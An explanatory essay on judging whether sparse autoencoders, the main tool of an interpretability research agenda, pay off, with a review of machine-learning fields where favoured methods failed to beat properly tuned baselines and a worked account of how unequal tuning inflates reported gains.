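# How an alignment research agenda should decide whether its central tool is paying off

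## What would it mean for a research agenda's main tool to pay off?

A research agenda is a programme of work, usually several years long, that a team organises around one goal and often one main method. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, has several agendas, including one in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic pursued until its priorities shifted toward nearer-term safety work. The goal was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. For much of the field, the tool for finding those components was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large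 dictionary. It became the field's central tool, the method in which researchers put most of their effort and hopes.

A team in this position can find it hard to tell whether its tool works. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described having this problem with SAEs, which they and much of the field had put a great deal of effort into. The SAEs' output had far more structure than chance would produce. But nobody had a list of the "true" concepts inside a language model to check it against, and the dictionary entries that became active on an arbitrary sentence did not seem to match clear explanations.

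"Paying off" could mean that the tool scores well on its own metrics, that it does some job better than the alternatives, or that it yields understanding that may matter later. A baker might buy an expensive new oven and find, using a thermometer, that it heats more evenly than the old one. Evenness is a proxy metric. It is easy to measure, and the baker hopes it tracks what matters, which is making bread that customers come back for. Making that bread is a downstream task, a job one can describe without mentioning the tool.

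The old oven is the baseline, the simpler or older method against which the baker judges the new one. Each oven has a tuning budget, meaning the number of settings tried, or the money and labour spent, to get the best from it. If the baker bakes forty trial loaves to find the right settings for the new oven but leaves the old one at its existing setting, better bread from the new oven may show only that trial loaves help. To have a tuned baseline, the baker would need to bake forty trial loaves in the old oven as well.

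Finally, suppose the new oven has a glass door, and the baker learns how a crust forms by watching through it. That knowledge might improve bread in any oven for years. The natural check is whether the baker can now predict how an unfamiliar dough will behave, since neither the thermometer nor a blind tasting would measure what the baker learned.

### Activations, probes and steering

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations, and at any one layer they form a list, or vector, x. A neuron is a single unit in a hidden layer, and its output is one number in such a list. Researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate neurons, and test the network on any input they like, as Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models into Understandable Components* points out, but they lack a way to tell what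 the numbers mean.

A linear probe detects one concept at a time from a model's activations. To detect harmful requests, for example, a team collects prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations on each, and fits one weight per neuron. The probe then computes the weighted sum of the activations, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and flags the request when the sum passes a threshold. This takes little compute, but it needs labelled examples, so it finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

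Steering changes activations, whereas a probe only reads them. The researcher adds a vector to x while the model runs and observes how the model's behaviour changes. A simple way to get the vector is to subtract the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE needs no labels. Researchers run a model on a large body of text, save the activations from one place in the network, and train a second, small network to copy each activation while using as few dictionary entries as possible. The first half of that network, the encoder, turns the activation x into a list of strengths z:

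z = s(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, b is a list of offsets, and s is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and zᵢ is the strength of latent i. A row of W works much like a linear probe that nobody has labelled. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = Dz + c

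Column i of D is the direction that belongs to latent i, and c is another list of offsets, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents, and λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for sparsity. The directions have a fixed length of one because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and stretching D. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that made the best-known early case for SAEs, uses essentially this method. Later designs changed the penalty. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of latents per input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic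 Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore writes the loss with a general sparsity term.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses a toy example with three colours in two dimensions, which works equally well with text concepts. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts: French text, computer code and medicine. The network gives each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the other two. French is (1, 0), code is (−0.5, 0.87) and medicine is (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has these same directions as the rows of W and the columns of D, and both offsets are zero.

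| Concepts present | Activation x | Wx (French, code, medicine) | Strengths z after ReLU | Reconstruction x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code at strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| French and code, each at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| All three, each at 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When code is the only concept present, the SAE recovers it at the right strength, even though the first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts and so doesn't show which one is present. When two concepts are present, the SAE finds the right pair but at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the SAE can't recover any of them. The scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together.

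The sparsity penalty is needed because many sets of strengths can reconstruct the activation equally well. In the first row, the strengths (1, 3, 1) rebuild it as exactly as (0, 2, 0) does, since the three directions sum to zero. The penalty is 5λ for the first set and 2λ for the second, so the second has the lower loss. The penalty also pulls the strength a little below its true value, which leaves some reconstruction error. If λ is 0.2 and only the code latent is active, at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.2a, which is smallest at a = 1.9 instead of the true value of 2.

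The loss has no term for what a latent means, so a person or another AI model has to look at the texts on which the latent is active and propose a name for it. The right names are known in advance in the toy case, but not in a language model.

### Why the field turned to sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons turned out to be poor candidates for components in language models, although they were the obvious place to look. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An earlier image model had a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), a parallel founding paper, also treats polysemantic neurons as a main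 obstacle to understanding networks.

The accepted explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, as in the toy case above. This is plausible because, although a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. An active concept then looks like faint activity in others, but this interference does little harm when concepts are rarely active.

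Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in small networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but their explanation became the field's working assumption. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, has since argued that the explanation was largely mistaken.

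If superposition was the problem, one remedy was to build models without it. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons still had mixed meanings. They explain why with a small calculation. In it, a model has one on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain of the next word on A and guesses among three words on the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

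The remaining option was to untangle a model after training. Mathematicians already had methods for this kind of problem, called dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on the SAE, partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that stronger algorithms might extract structure that the model could not use. An SAE resembles an ordinary layer of a language model and should be about as good at separating concepts.

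They applied it to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activations, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent was active mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the data but 81% of the places where the latent was active. No single neuron did anything similar. To check that the latent affected the model's output as well as describing its input, they used a form of steering. They gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and compared what it wrote next with and without the latent fixed at its highest observed value. They acknowledged picking this and a few other latents because they were easy to analyse.

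Bricken and colleagues expected that a good dictionary would let them monitor a network for a particular concept, change its behaviour predictably, and show that it was using a given property of its input. A 2023 essay in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, described the work on superposition as a foundation for larger aims, including analysing massive networks. Over the next year or so, other groups trained bigger dictionaries and released them for general use. Betting on dictionaries was reasonable because latents looked readable where neurons had not, but this left open whether latents would do any practical job better than a linear probe.

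### What evidence each kind of payoff needs

For an SAE, scoring well on its own metrics means a low reconstruction error with few active latents. Both numbers are easy to compute by running the SAE on fresh activations. From the start, Bricken and colleagues were uneasy about relying on these metrics. They looked for a single score that could serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the dictionary and the data, generally failed to track how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead combined several signals, including reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and their own reading of the results.

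Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how the team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. In retrospect, the team did not know what a lower but still non-zero reconstruction error meant, or how low it had to be for an SAE to be good enough for any particular purpose. A proxy metric like this can help a team choose between two SAEs, but it is weak evidence on whether the team should be building SAEs at all.

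To show that its tool does a job better than the alternatives, a team needs a downstream task and a tuned baseline. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers, they should already make something possible that was not easy before. They wanted an objectively scored task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might plausibly have an edge, and a fair comparison with well-implemented baselines. This sort of evidence takes more work to produce, and the tool can lose the comparison, as SAEs did several times. The evidence is also narrow, since a loss on one task doesn't show that the tool would lose on others.

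The claim about later understanding is the hardest to test. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for it with an analogy from programming. Printing out a few values at a time gives a programmer a sketchy and sometimes misleading picture of a fault, while a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer had not noticed making. Gao adds that future AI systems will probably differ a great deal from current ones, so knowing *why* a safety method works is worth more than knowing that it works today. Comparing the tool with a linear probe on one current model would miss most of this value.

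The claim still needs evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks for baselines when a project's contribution is a method, and for tested, non-trivial predictions when its contribution is understanding. Gao proposes stricter checks, such as replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the researchers' explanations and seeing whether the model still performs as well. Success at a job cannot replace such checks. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent may predict a text's sentiment, or be useful for steering it, without being what the model uses to judge sentiment.

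Some researchers doubt that one should ask for a plan of use. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This seems right about some breakthroughs, but it gives a team no way to tell slow success from failure. Gao is more demanding and holds that progress in understanding should be measurable, even without a watertight definition of full understanding. He concedes that the strongest measures devised so far give every existing technique a score of zero, so for now researchers have to use weaker ones.

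## Where did favoured methods fail to beat tuned baselines?

Interpretability researchers put years into a method and then found that a simpler one did as well. Between 2017 and 2025, the same thing happened in at least six other areas of machine learning and computational science. Each time, someone tuned the older method properly or implemented it efficiently, and much of the reported progress disappeared. How much survived varies by case, and researchers are still arguing about the most recent one, on predicting the effects of gene changes.

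### Language models before the transformer

In 2016 the leading language models were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. Two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, had overtaken it in published results. NAS was named after the neural architecture search that had picked it automatically from thousands of candidates. Researchers scored these models by perplexity. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

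Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) re-ran the comparison in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They gave every design the same number of trainable parameters and let an automatic tuner choose the learning rate, how to divide the parameters between parts of the network, and the strength of several safeguards against overfitting. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. The table shows test perplexities on two standard English text datasets for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

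| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, after tuning | Wikitext-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last to first. All three improved on Penn Treebank, but the LSTM improved by more than ten points and the others by three or four. Melis and colleagues think the Highway Network gained less most likely because its inventors had already tuned it extensively while developing it, which is nearly unavoidable. They also retrained their best models from different random starting points and concluded that a gap of 1.0 was larger than noise.

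The comparison tested the LSTM at several depths but each rival at only one, which favoured the LSTM. This matters on Penn Treebank, where the LSTM and the NAS model effectively tied when both had one layer, scoring 59.5 and 59.7. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the LSTM and the Highway Network also tied, with NAS a little behind. The newer designs were therefore roughly as good as the LSTM, and their apparent advantage had come mostly from better tuning. The ranking is now only of historical interest, because transformers, which also date from 2017, replaced recurrent networks in language modelling within a few years.

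### Film ratings and the Netflix Prize

A language-model laboratory could at least find the error by using enough computing time. But researchers working on recommender systems, which predict what a user will like, lacked experience with the old method.

MovieLens 10M is a public set of about ten million film ratings. Researchers hide a tenth of the ratings, predict them from the rest, and report the root-mean-square error, a kind of average miss. The classic method, matrix factorisation, gives each user u and each film i a short list of numbers, pᵤ and qᵢ, and predicts the rating as pᵤ·qᵢ, the sum of the products of matching entries, plus an offset for the user and one for the film. Between 2013 and 2017, a series of papers at leading conferences lowered the best reported error from 0.7815 to 0.7634. Most of the errors they reported for versions of matrix factorisation were far higher, up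 to 0.8256.

Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, had reasons to distrust those higher figures. Two of them, 0.803 and 0.8256, belonged to what was essentially one method under two names. A Bayesian version, which averages over many plausible sets of numbers instead of settling on one, had been the best form of matrix factorisation on an earlier dataset, yet here it supposedly scored 0.8197, among the worst results of all. When they ran it themselves it scored 0.7633, level with the best of the new methods. Ordinary matrix factorisation scored 0.7720, ahead of several of them. Adding ideas from 2008 and 2009, which use the date of each rating and the list of films each user has rated, brought the error down to 0.7523, and one further variation took it to 0.7485. (Some of these refined models knew which films a user had rated in the hidden tenth,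 though not the ratings. Without that knowledge they did slightly worse. The plain Bayesian result doesn't depend on it.)

The search that produced the 0.7720 tried only four values of one setting and two of another, but Rendle and colleagues already knew which settings were likely to work. Rendle had written the software, and Koren had introduced the ideas from 2008 and 2009. They also used up to 512 numbers to represent each user and each film, because they had learned that larger models do better if the other settings are right. A tuning budget that counts only the settings tried would leave out this prior knowledge.

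Much of their experience came from the Netflix Prize, a contest to reduce the error of Netflix's own recommender by 10%, which a team won in 2009 after about three years. Matrix factorisation did poorly at first there too, but contestants kept returning to it, and the plain method's error on the public leaderboard's data fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. Better use of the same model therefore reduced error by about as much as the contest's leaders did between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes with far more complex systems.

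Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to incentives. Netflix contestants got credit for a low error however they achieved it, and improving a familiar method was the most reliable way to climb the leaderboard. So people re-ran one another's methods until the results stabilised. On MovieLens the reward was a publication, and reviewers look for novelty. Somebody who cut matrix factorisation's error from 0.82 to 0.76 would have had little to publish, so nobody tried very hard, and each new paper could report a large gain over the same poor baselines. The papers were not careless by the standards of the field, since they reported searches over settings and statistical significance, and used public data.

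The explanation is plausible and fits the history of both datasets, but two datasets can't establish it, and the Netflix Prize also had prize money and many contestants. Rendle and colleagues did not retune the newer methods, and they concede that careful tuning might improve those too. Their result leaves open whether the newer methods are better than matrix factorisation, but it does mean that five years of published comparisons were no evidence that they are. Rendle and colleagues also credit the same papers with useful techniques.

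### Neural networks that recommend

By then, most researchers had moved from predicting ratings to a more practical task, choosing a short list of items to show each user, and neural networks dominated it. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a neural network for this task. They could get the code and data to work for seven. They then repeated those seven papers' experiments with simple methods added, trying 35 settings for each simple method.

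The crudest of these recommends the most popular items to everyone. The nearest-neighbour methods recommend items similar to those a user has already chosen, where two items count as similar if the same people chose both:

sᵢⱼ = rᵢ·rⱼ / (‖rᵢ‖‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ is a list with a 1 for each user who chose item i and a 0 for everyone else. The setting h reduces the similarity of items with few users. Suppose the same two people chose two obscure items, and the same 200 people chose two popular ones. With h = 0, both pairs have a similarity of 1, although two people are hardly any evidence. With h = 10, the obscure pair drops to 2/12, or 0.17, while the popular pair drops only to 200/210, or 0.95. One of the seven papers compared its network with a nearest-neighbour method that lacked h. In another, the researchers varied only the number of neighbours.

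After tuning, simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. On one dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, against 42% for one of the networks. The well-known network neural collaborative filtering beat the nearest-neighbour methods on MovieLens, by 55% to 49%, but lost narrowly to a simple linear model from 2011. On a second dataset it was no better than the nearest-neighbour methods. Later papers still used it as their baseline, so a new network could appear to advance the field by beating an older one that had never clearly beaten the simple methods.

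The oddest results came from a network called SpectralCF, which beat the best simple method by 50% on the training and test split its inventors had published. But popular items dominated that test set far more than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data at random, as the original paper described, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items. They asked the network's inventors about this and received no explanation.

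The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. It also beat the tuned linear model by up to 5% on some measures, but not on the measure for which both had been tuned, where the difference vanished.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran the networks with the settings reported in the original papers instead of tuning them again. This seems fair, since the data were the same and the inventors had every reason to choose good settings. A larger worry is that they could not test most of the papers. In their follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), they got the networks from 12 of 26 papers to work. With more linear models among the baselines, only one of the 12 networks clearly beat every older method, and on only one dataset. The re-evaluations have little bearing on companies'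 continued use of neural recommenders, which mostly involves far more data and richer inputs, such as text and images, than these small benchmarks contain.

### Fourteen years of image similarity

Repeated use of a weak baseline did more damage in metric learning, where researchers train a network to place images of the same thing close together, so that a search with one photograph of a bird finds others of its species. The two classic training objectives date from 2006. The contrastive loss takes one pair of matching images, at distance d₁, and one pair of non-matching images, at distance d₂, and penalises matching pairs further apart than a and non-matching pairs closer than b:

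L = max(0, d₁ − a) + max(0, b − d₂)

The triplet loss takes one image, a match and a non-match, and asks only that the match be closer by some margin m:

L = max(0, d₁ − d₂ + m)

By 2019, many papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss and to improve on the triplet loss by nearly 50%.

In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They used the same network, image processing and batch size throughout, and gave each method 50 rounds of automatic search over settings. They chose settings using half of the image categories, kept the other half for the final test, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows how often the image nearest to a query was a correct match.

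| Dataset | No metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best of the 12 newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1% | 68.1% | 64.2% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 46.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 85.5% |
| Online products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 72.7% | 76.2% |

The newer methods did not improve on the contrastive loss for birds, and improved on it by three or four percentage points for cars and products. Even this comparison slightly overstates their performance, because the last column shows the best result out of 12, chosen after the fact. The best methods for cars and products also came from face recognition, a neighbouring field whose methods metric-learning papers had consistently left out.

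Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low figures for the old methods to a 2016 paper. Its implementation of the contrastive loss used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images would supply 16 of its 496 possible pairs. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low figures instead of running the old methods themselves, while also changing things other than the method. One much-cited 2017 paper compared a method built on a newer network with rivals built on an older one. Even without any metric learning, the newer network scored 48.7% on bird images and the older one 41.1%. Most papers also used test-set results to choose settings.

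The remaining gain was modest and appeared on two of the three datasets. One of the losses that failed to beat the contrastive loss on the bird dataset was a 2016 design that Musgrave and colleagues call NT-Xent. It has since become a standard tool for training networks without labels, so it was useful for other work even though it did not improve image search.

### Faster solutions to the equations of fluids

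In the cases so far, anyone with the computing time could have run the old method, though running it well took practice. Neural networks that solve fluid equations had to compete with programs from another discipline, numerical analysis, where researchers have spent decades writing solvers for these equations. A typical solver divides space into cells, and using more cells makes the answer more accurate but takes longer. From 2016 on, papers reported neural networks that solved the equations tens, hundreds or thousands of times faster.

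McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that the network outperformed the solver. They judged a comparison fair if it met two conditions: the methods had equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver was an efficient one for the equation. Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) failed at least one condition, 14 met both, and two were doubtful. The papers that met both tended to report smaller gains.

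The condition about accuracy matters because researchers usually train the network on the output of a very accurate solver and then time it against that same solver. The network's answers are less accurate, and the solver would also run faster if it could be less accurate. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, by this reasoning, one could conclude that a solver is orders of magnitude faster than itself.

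They re-ran ten of the comparisons with better baselines, mostly from highly cited papers. The most cited paper had reported a network up to 1,000 times faster than a solver on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Against a more suitable solver on a 7 by 7 grid, the network was 7 times faster. In the second most cited, a network reported as 24 times faster was 10 times slower. Another network, reported as 80 times faster, was "slightly slower". Dresdner and colleagues had already found the same on a different kind of chip, in one of the few papers in the review to report a loss. The standard solver outperformed the network in seven of the ten comparisons, and the network kept a smaller advantage in the other three.

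McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence for something like Rendle's account of incentives. They took a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that researchers know to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only five mentioned in the abstract how the method compared in speed or computation, whereas 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver did. Researchers seem to report the comparison when it favours their method. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that these incentives are especially strong in this field because careers depend on the presumption that machine learning will help science. They also give more innocent causes. Machine-learning researchers often don't know which solver is best for an equation, and numerical analysts have published few benchmarks that would tell them.

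They judged fairness themselves, and the ten re-runs were not a random sample, so seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The review also left out weather and climate models and the problem of inferring an equation's unknown parameters from data. Its conclusions may not hold for those areas, or for papers since April 2023.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists can turn individual genes up or down in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Nobody can test every pair of genes, so a model that predicted the results of untested experiments would save a lot of laboratory work. By 2024 several groups had built foundation models, which are large networks trained on data from millions of cells. Two of these, scGPT and scFoundation, were claimed to be able to make such predictions.

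*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. The first experiment used measurements from cells in which biologists had increased the activity of either one of 100 genes or one of 124 gene pairs. The models trained on all the single-gene data and half the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other half. Prediction error was the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes.

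One baseline predicts that nothing changes. The other adds up the separate effects of genes A and B:

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

Here y_A and y_B are the measured activities, on a logarithmic scale, after turning up each gene alone, and y₀ is the activity in untreated cells. This baseline has no settings to tune and uses no data on pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors. Biologists care most about the pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum. The additive baseline cannot find these pairs because it always predicts the sum, and none of the networks beat the prediction of no change at finding them. For most genes, three of the foundation models predicted nearly the same activity whichever genes the biologists had turned up.

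A second experiment tested the models on single genes whose alteration was not in their training data. No network consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response to the alterations in the training data. To see whether the foundation models had learned anything useful, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put their internal descriptions of genes into the linear model. It then beat the average and matched or beat scGPT itself, but did not consistently beat a linear model without those descriptions. The only approach that consistently beat all the others was a linear model with data from similar experiments on a different type of cell, which helped more than a large quantity of general data.

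Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took unusual care to be fair to the networks, asking the inventors of each model to review their code. The inventors of one, CPA, thought they saw a problem and sent a correction, but the corrected version did worse, so the team reported the original results. The comparison was limited to four datasets, all from cancer cells, and the team stopped fine-tuning after three days, which meant only five passes through the data for scFoundation.

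Other groups found similar results. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer devised a simple baseline that beat the best deep networks. In *Systema* (2025), Viñas Torné and colleagues reported that simple averages performed comparably to three established models, including scGPT, across ten datasets.

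Defenders of deep learning replied that the critics had used the wrong measures. *PerturBench* (2024), a set of benchmarks for these models, objects that several critical studies, including that of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, relied only on squared error. The published version of the Ahlmann-Eltze paper also used a correlation between predicted and observed changes, and reached the same overall result. But Miller and colleagues argued in October 2025, in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, that both measures are often poor at telling informative predictions from uninformative ones. They tested 13 measures on 14 datasets, using predictions they knew to be good and others they knew to be uninformative. On the measures that separated the two well, deep networks beat the average, the no-change prediction and the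 linear model, and sometimes the additive baseline.

Part of this objection is surely right. Altering almost any gene tends to shift a cell's activity in a common direction, and a model that predicts only this shift will correlate well with the measurements. If such a model scores well on a measure, a good model has little room to score higher. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber made this point themselves when they presented both Systema and the proposal from Miller and colleagues at an EMBL (2025) workshop. But choosing measures after a loss also makes it easier to find one on which the favoured method wins.

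The largest comparison since then, *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), ran 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures and found mixed results. For pairs of genes, additive and linear baselines often still beat more complex models when the training data included at least one of the genes alone. PerturbNet, a deep network, was clearly best at identifying which genes change most, with an average overlap of 0.56 with the true list for single genes. Most other methods failed at this on several datasets. The foundation models, a group that excludes PerturbNet, drifted toward predicting an average response once fine-tuned. No method reliably made predictions that transferred from one cell type to another. On a related task, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*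 reported another win for a simple method in July 2026. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether foundation models do better on other measures.

### How long the errors lasted and who found them

The durations in the table run from the first prominent claims to the main re-evaluation, and are approximate.

| Field | How long the claims stood | Who re-ran the comparison | What the favoured methods kept |
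|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1 year | Melis and colleagues | Rough equality with the old design |
| Film ratings | 5 years | Rendle and colleagues | Unknown, since nobody retuned them |
| Recommended lists | 4 years | Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | A clear gain over simple heuristics for 1 network in 7 |
| Metric learning | 4 years | Musgrave and colleagues | 3 to 4 points on two datasets of three |
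| Fluid equations | 8 years | McGreivy and Hakim | A reduced advantage in 3 re-runs of 10 |
| Gene changes | 1 to 2 years | Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | An advantage on some measures, still in dispute |

The error seems to have lasted longest where running the baseline well took knowledge the field lacked. Choosing a good solver for a fluid equation takes years of training in numerical analysis, whereas the additive baseline for gene pairs takes one line of arithmetic, and critics tried it almost as soon as the foundation models appeared. Six cases are too few to be confident about this, and they include only cases where somebody eventually checked the baseline.

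The people who ran the main comparisons had not invented the favoured methods, and several knew the old ones unusually well. Koren had helped to develop matrix factorisation for the Netflix Prize, and McGreivy and Hakim are plasma physicists who kept to equations they understood. Such people are best placed to get good results from a baseline. They may also want it to win, which is a reason to let the new method's inventors check the code, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did.

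Few of the favoured methods were useless. The Highway Network was a good language model, and the newer metric-learning losses were all far better than no metric learning. Some methods did fail outright, such as the networks that did worse than a list of popular items and the fluid solvers that were ten times slower than the standard ones. More often, the new method was about as good as the old one but took more resources to build and run. When a team is deciding how to spend its next two years, that can be reason enough to drop a method that works.

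## How does a weak baseline mislead?

Suppose two methods, A and B, are equally good. Each method's score depends on its settings, and across the plausible settings the scores of both follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 1. The team that invented A tries 50 settings for it and reports the best score. The team runs B once, at its default setting, and gets about 70.

Any one setting of A has a 98.6% chance of scoring below 72.2. The chance that all 50 do is 0.986⁵⁰, or about one half, so the best of them will probably land near 72.2. The team reports an improvement of 2.2 points, although A is no better than B. If it also tries 50 settings of B, B's best score is about 72.2 too, and the expected gap is zero. (In any one comparison luck will still put one method ahead, typically by about half a point.)

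| Settings tried for A | Expected best score of A | Expected lead of A if B gets 1 setting | Expected lead of A if B gets 50 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 71.5 | 1.5 | −0.7 |
| 50 | 72.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 72.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Trying ten settings for the baseline raises its score by 1.5 points, and trying forty more adds only 0.7, so even a modest search removes most of the false gap.

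The meaning of the 2.2 points depends on why the scores vary. If some settings really are better than others, A will keep its 72.2 in later use, but the team is wrong to credit A with a gain that B could have had too. If all the settings are equally good and the scores differ by chance, perhaps because the test is short, A will fall back to about 70 on new data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this second problem maximisation bias and points out that a team can raise its reported score without changing its algorithm by trying 100 or 1,000 equally good settings. Real comparisons usually suffer from both problems.

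### Unequal tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient way to adapt a trained language model to a new task. It trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Researchers have proposed many variants and reported large gains for some. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found that 46 of 64 papers on such variants used a fixed learning rate (the setting that controls how far the weights move at each training step). They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants over a wide range of learning rates, and all ten peaked within 1 to 2% of one another. The best learning rate for plain LoRA differed from that of one variant by a factor of ten.

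Testing both methods at the same setting can mislead, because the setting may suit one of them much better. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that, at a very low learning rate, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64% on school maths problems and plain LoRA scored 53%. LoRA-GA starts with training signals about 100 times larger, so it could learn at a rate that was too low for plain LoRA. At better rates, plain LoRA reached a higher peak score than most of the variants.

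Comparisons of optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights during training, have the same problem. One proposed change to the Muon optimiser weakens weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, as training goes on. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) ran Muon with and without the change at one shared setting, and the change reduced the computing needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned both versions, the factor was 1.03, so about 90% of the advantage had come from the setting. The remaining advantage seems to be real, since it appeared in all four paired runs, and it grew with model size. However, the largest model was tiny by current standards, and the larger sizes had only one run per setting.

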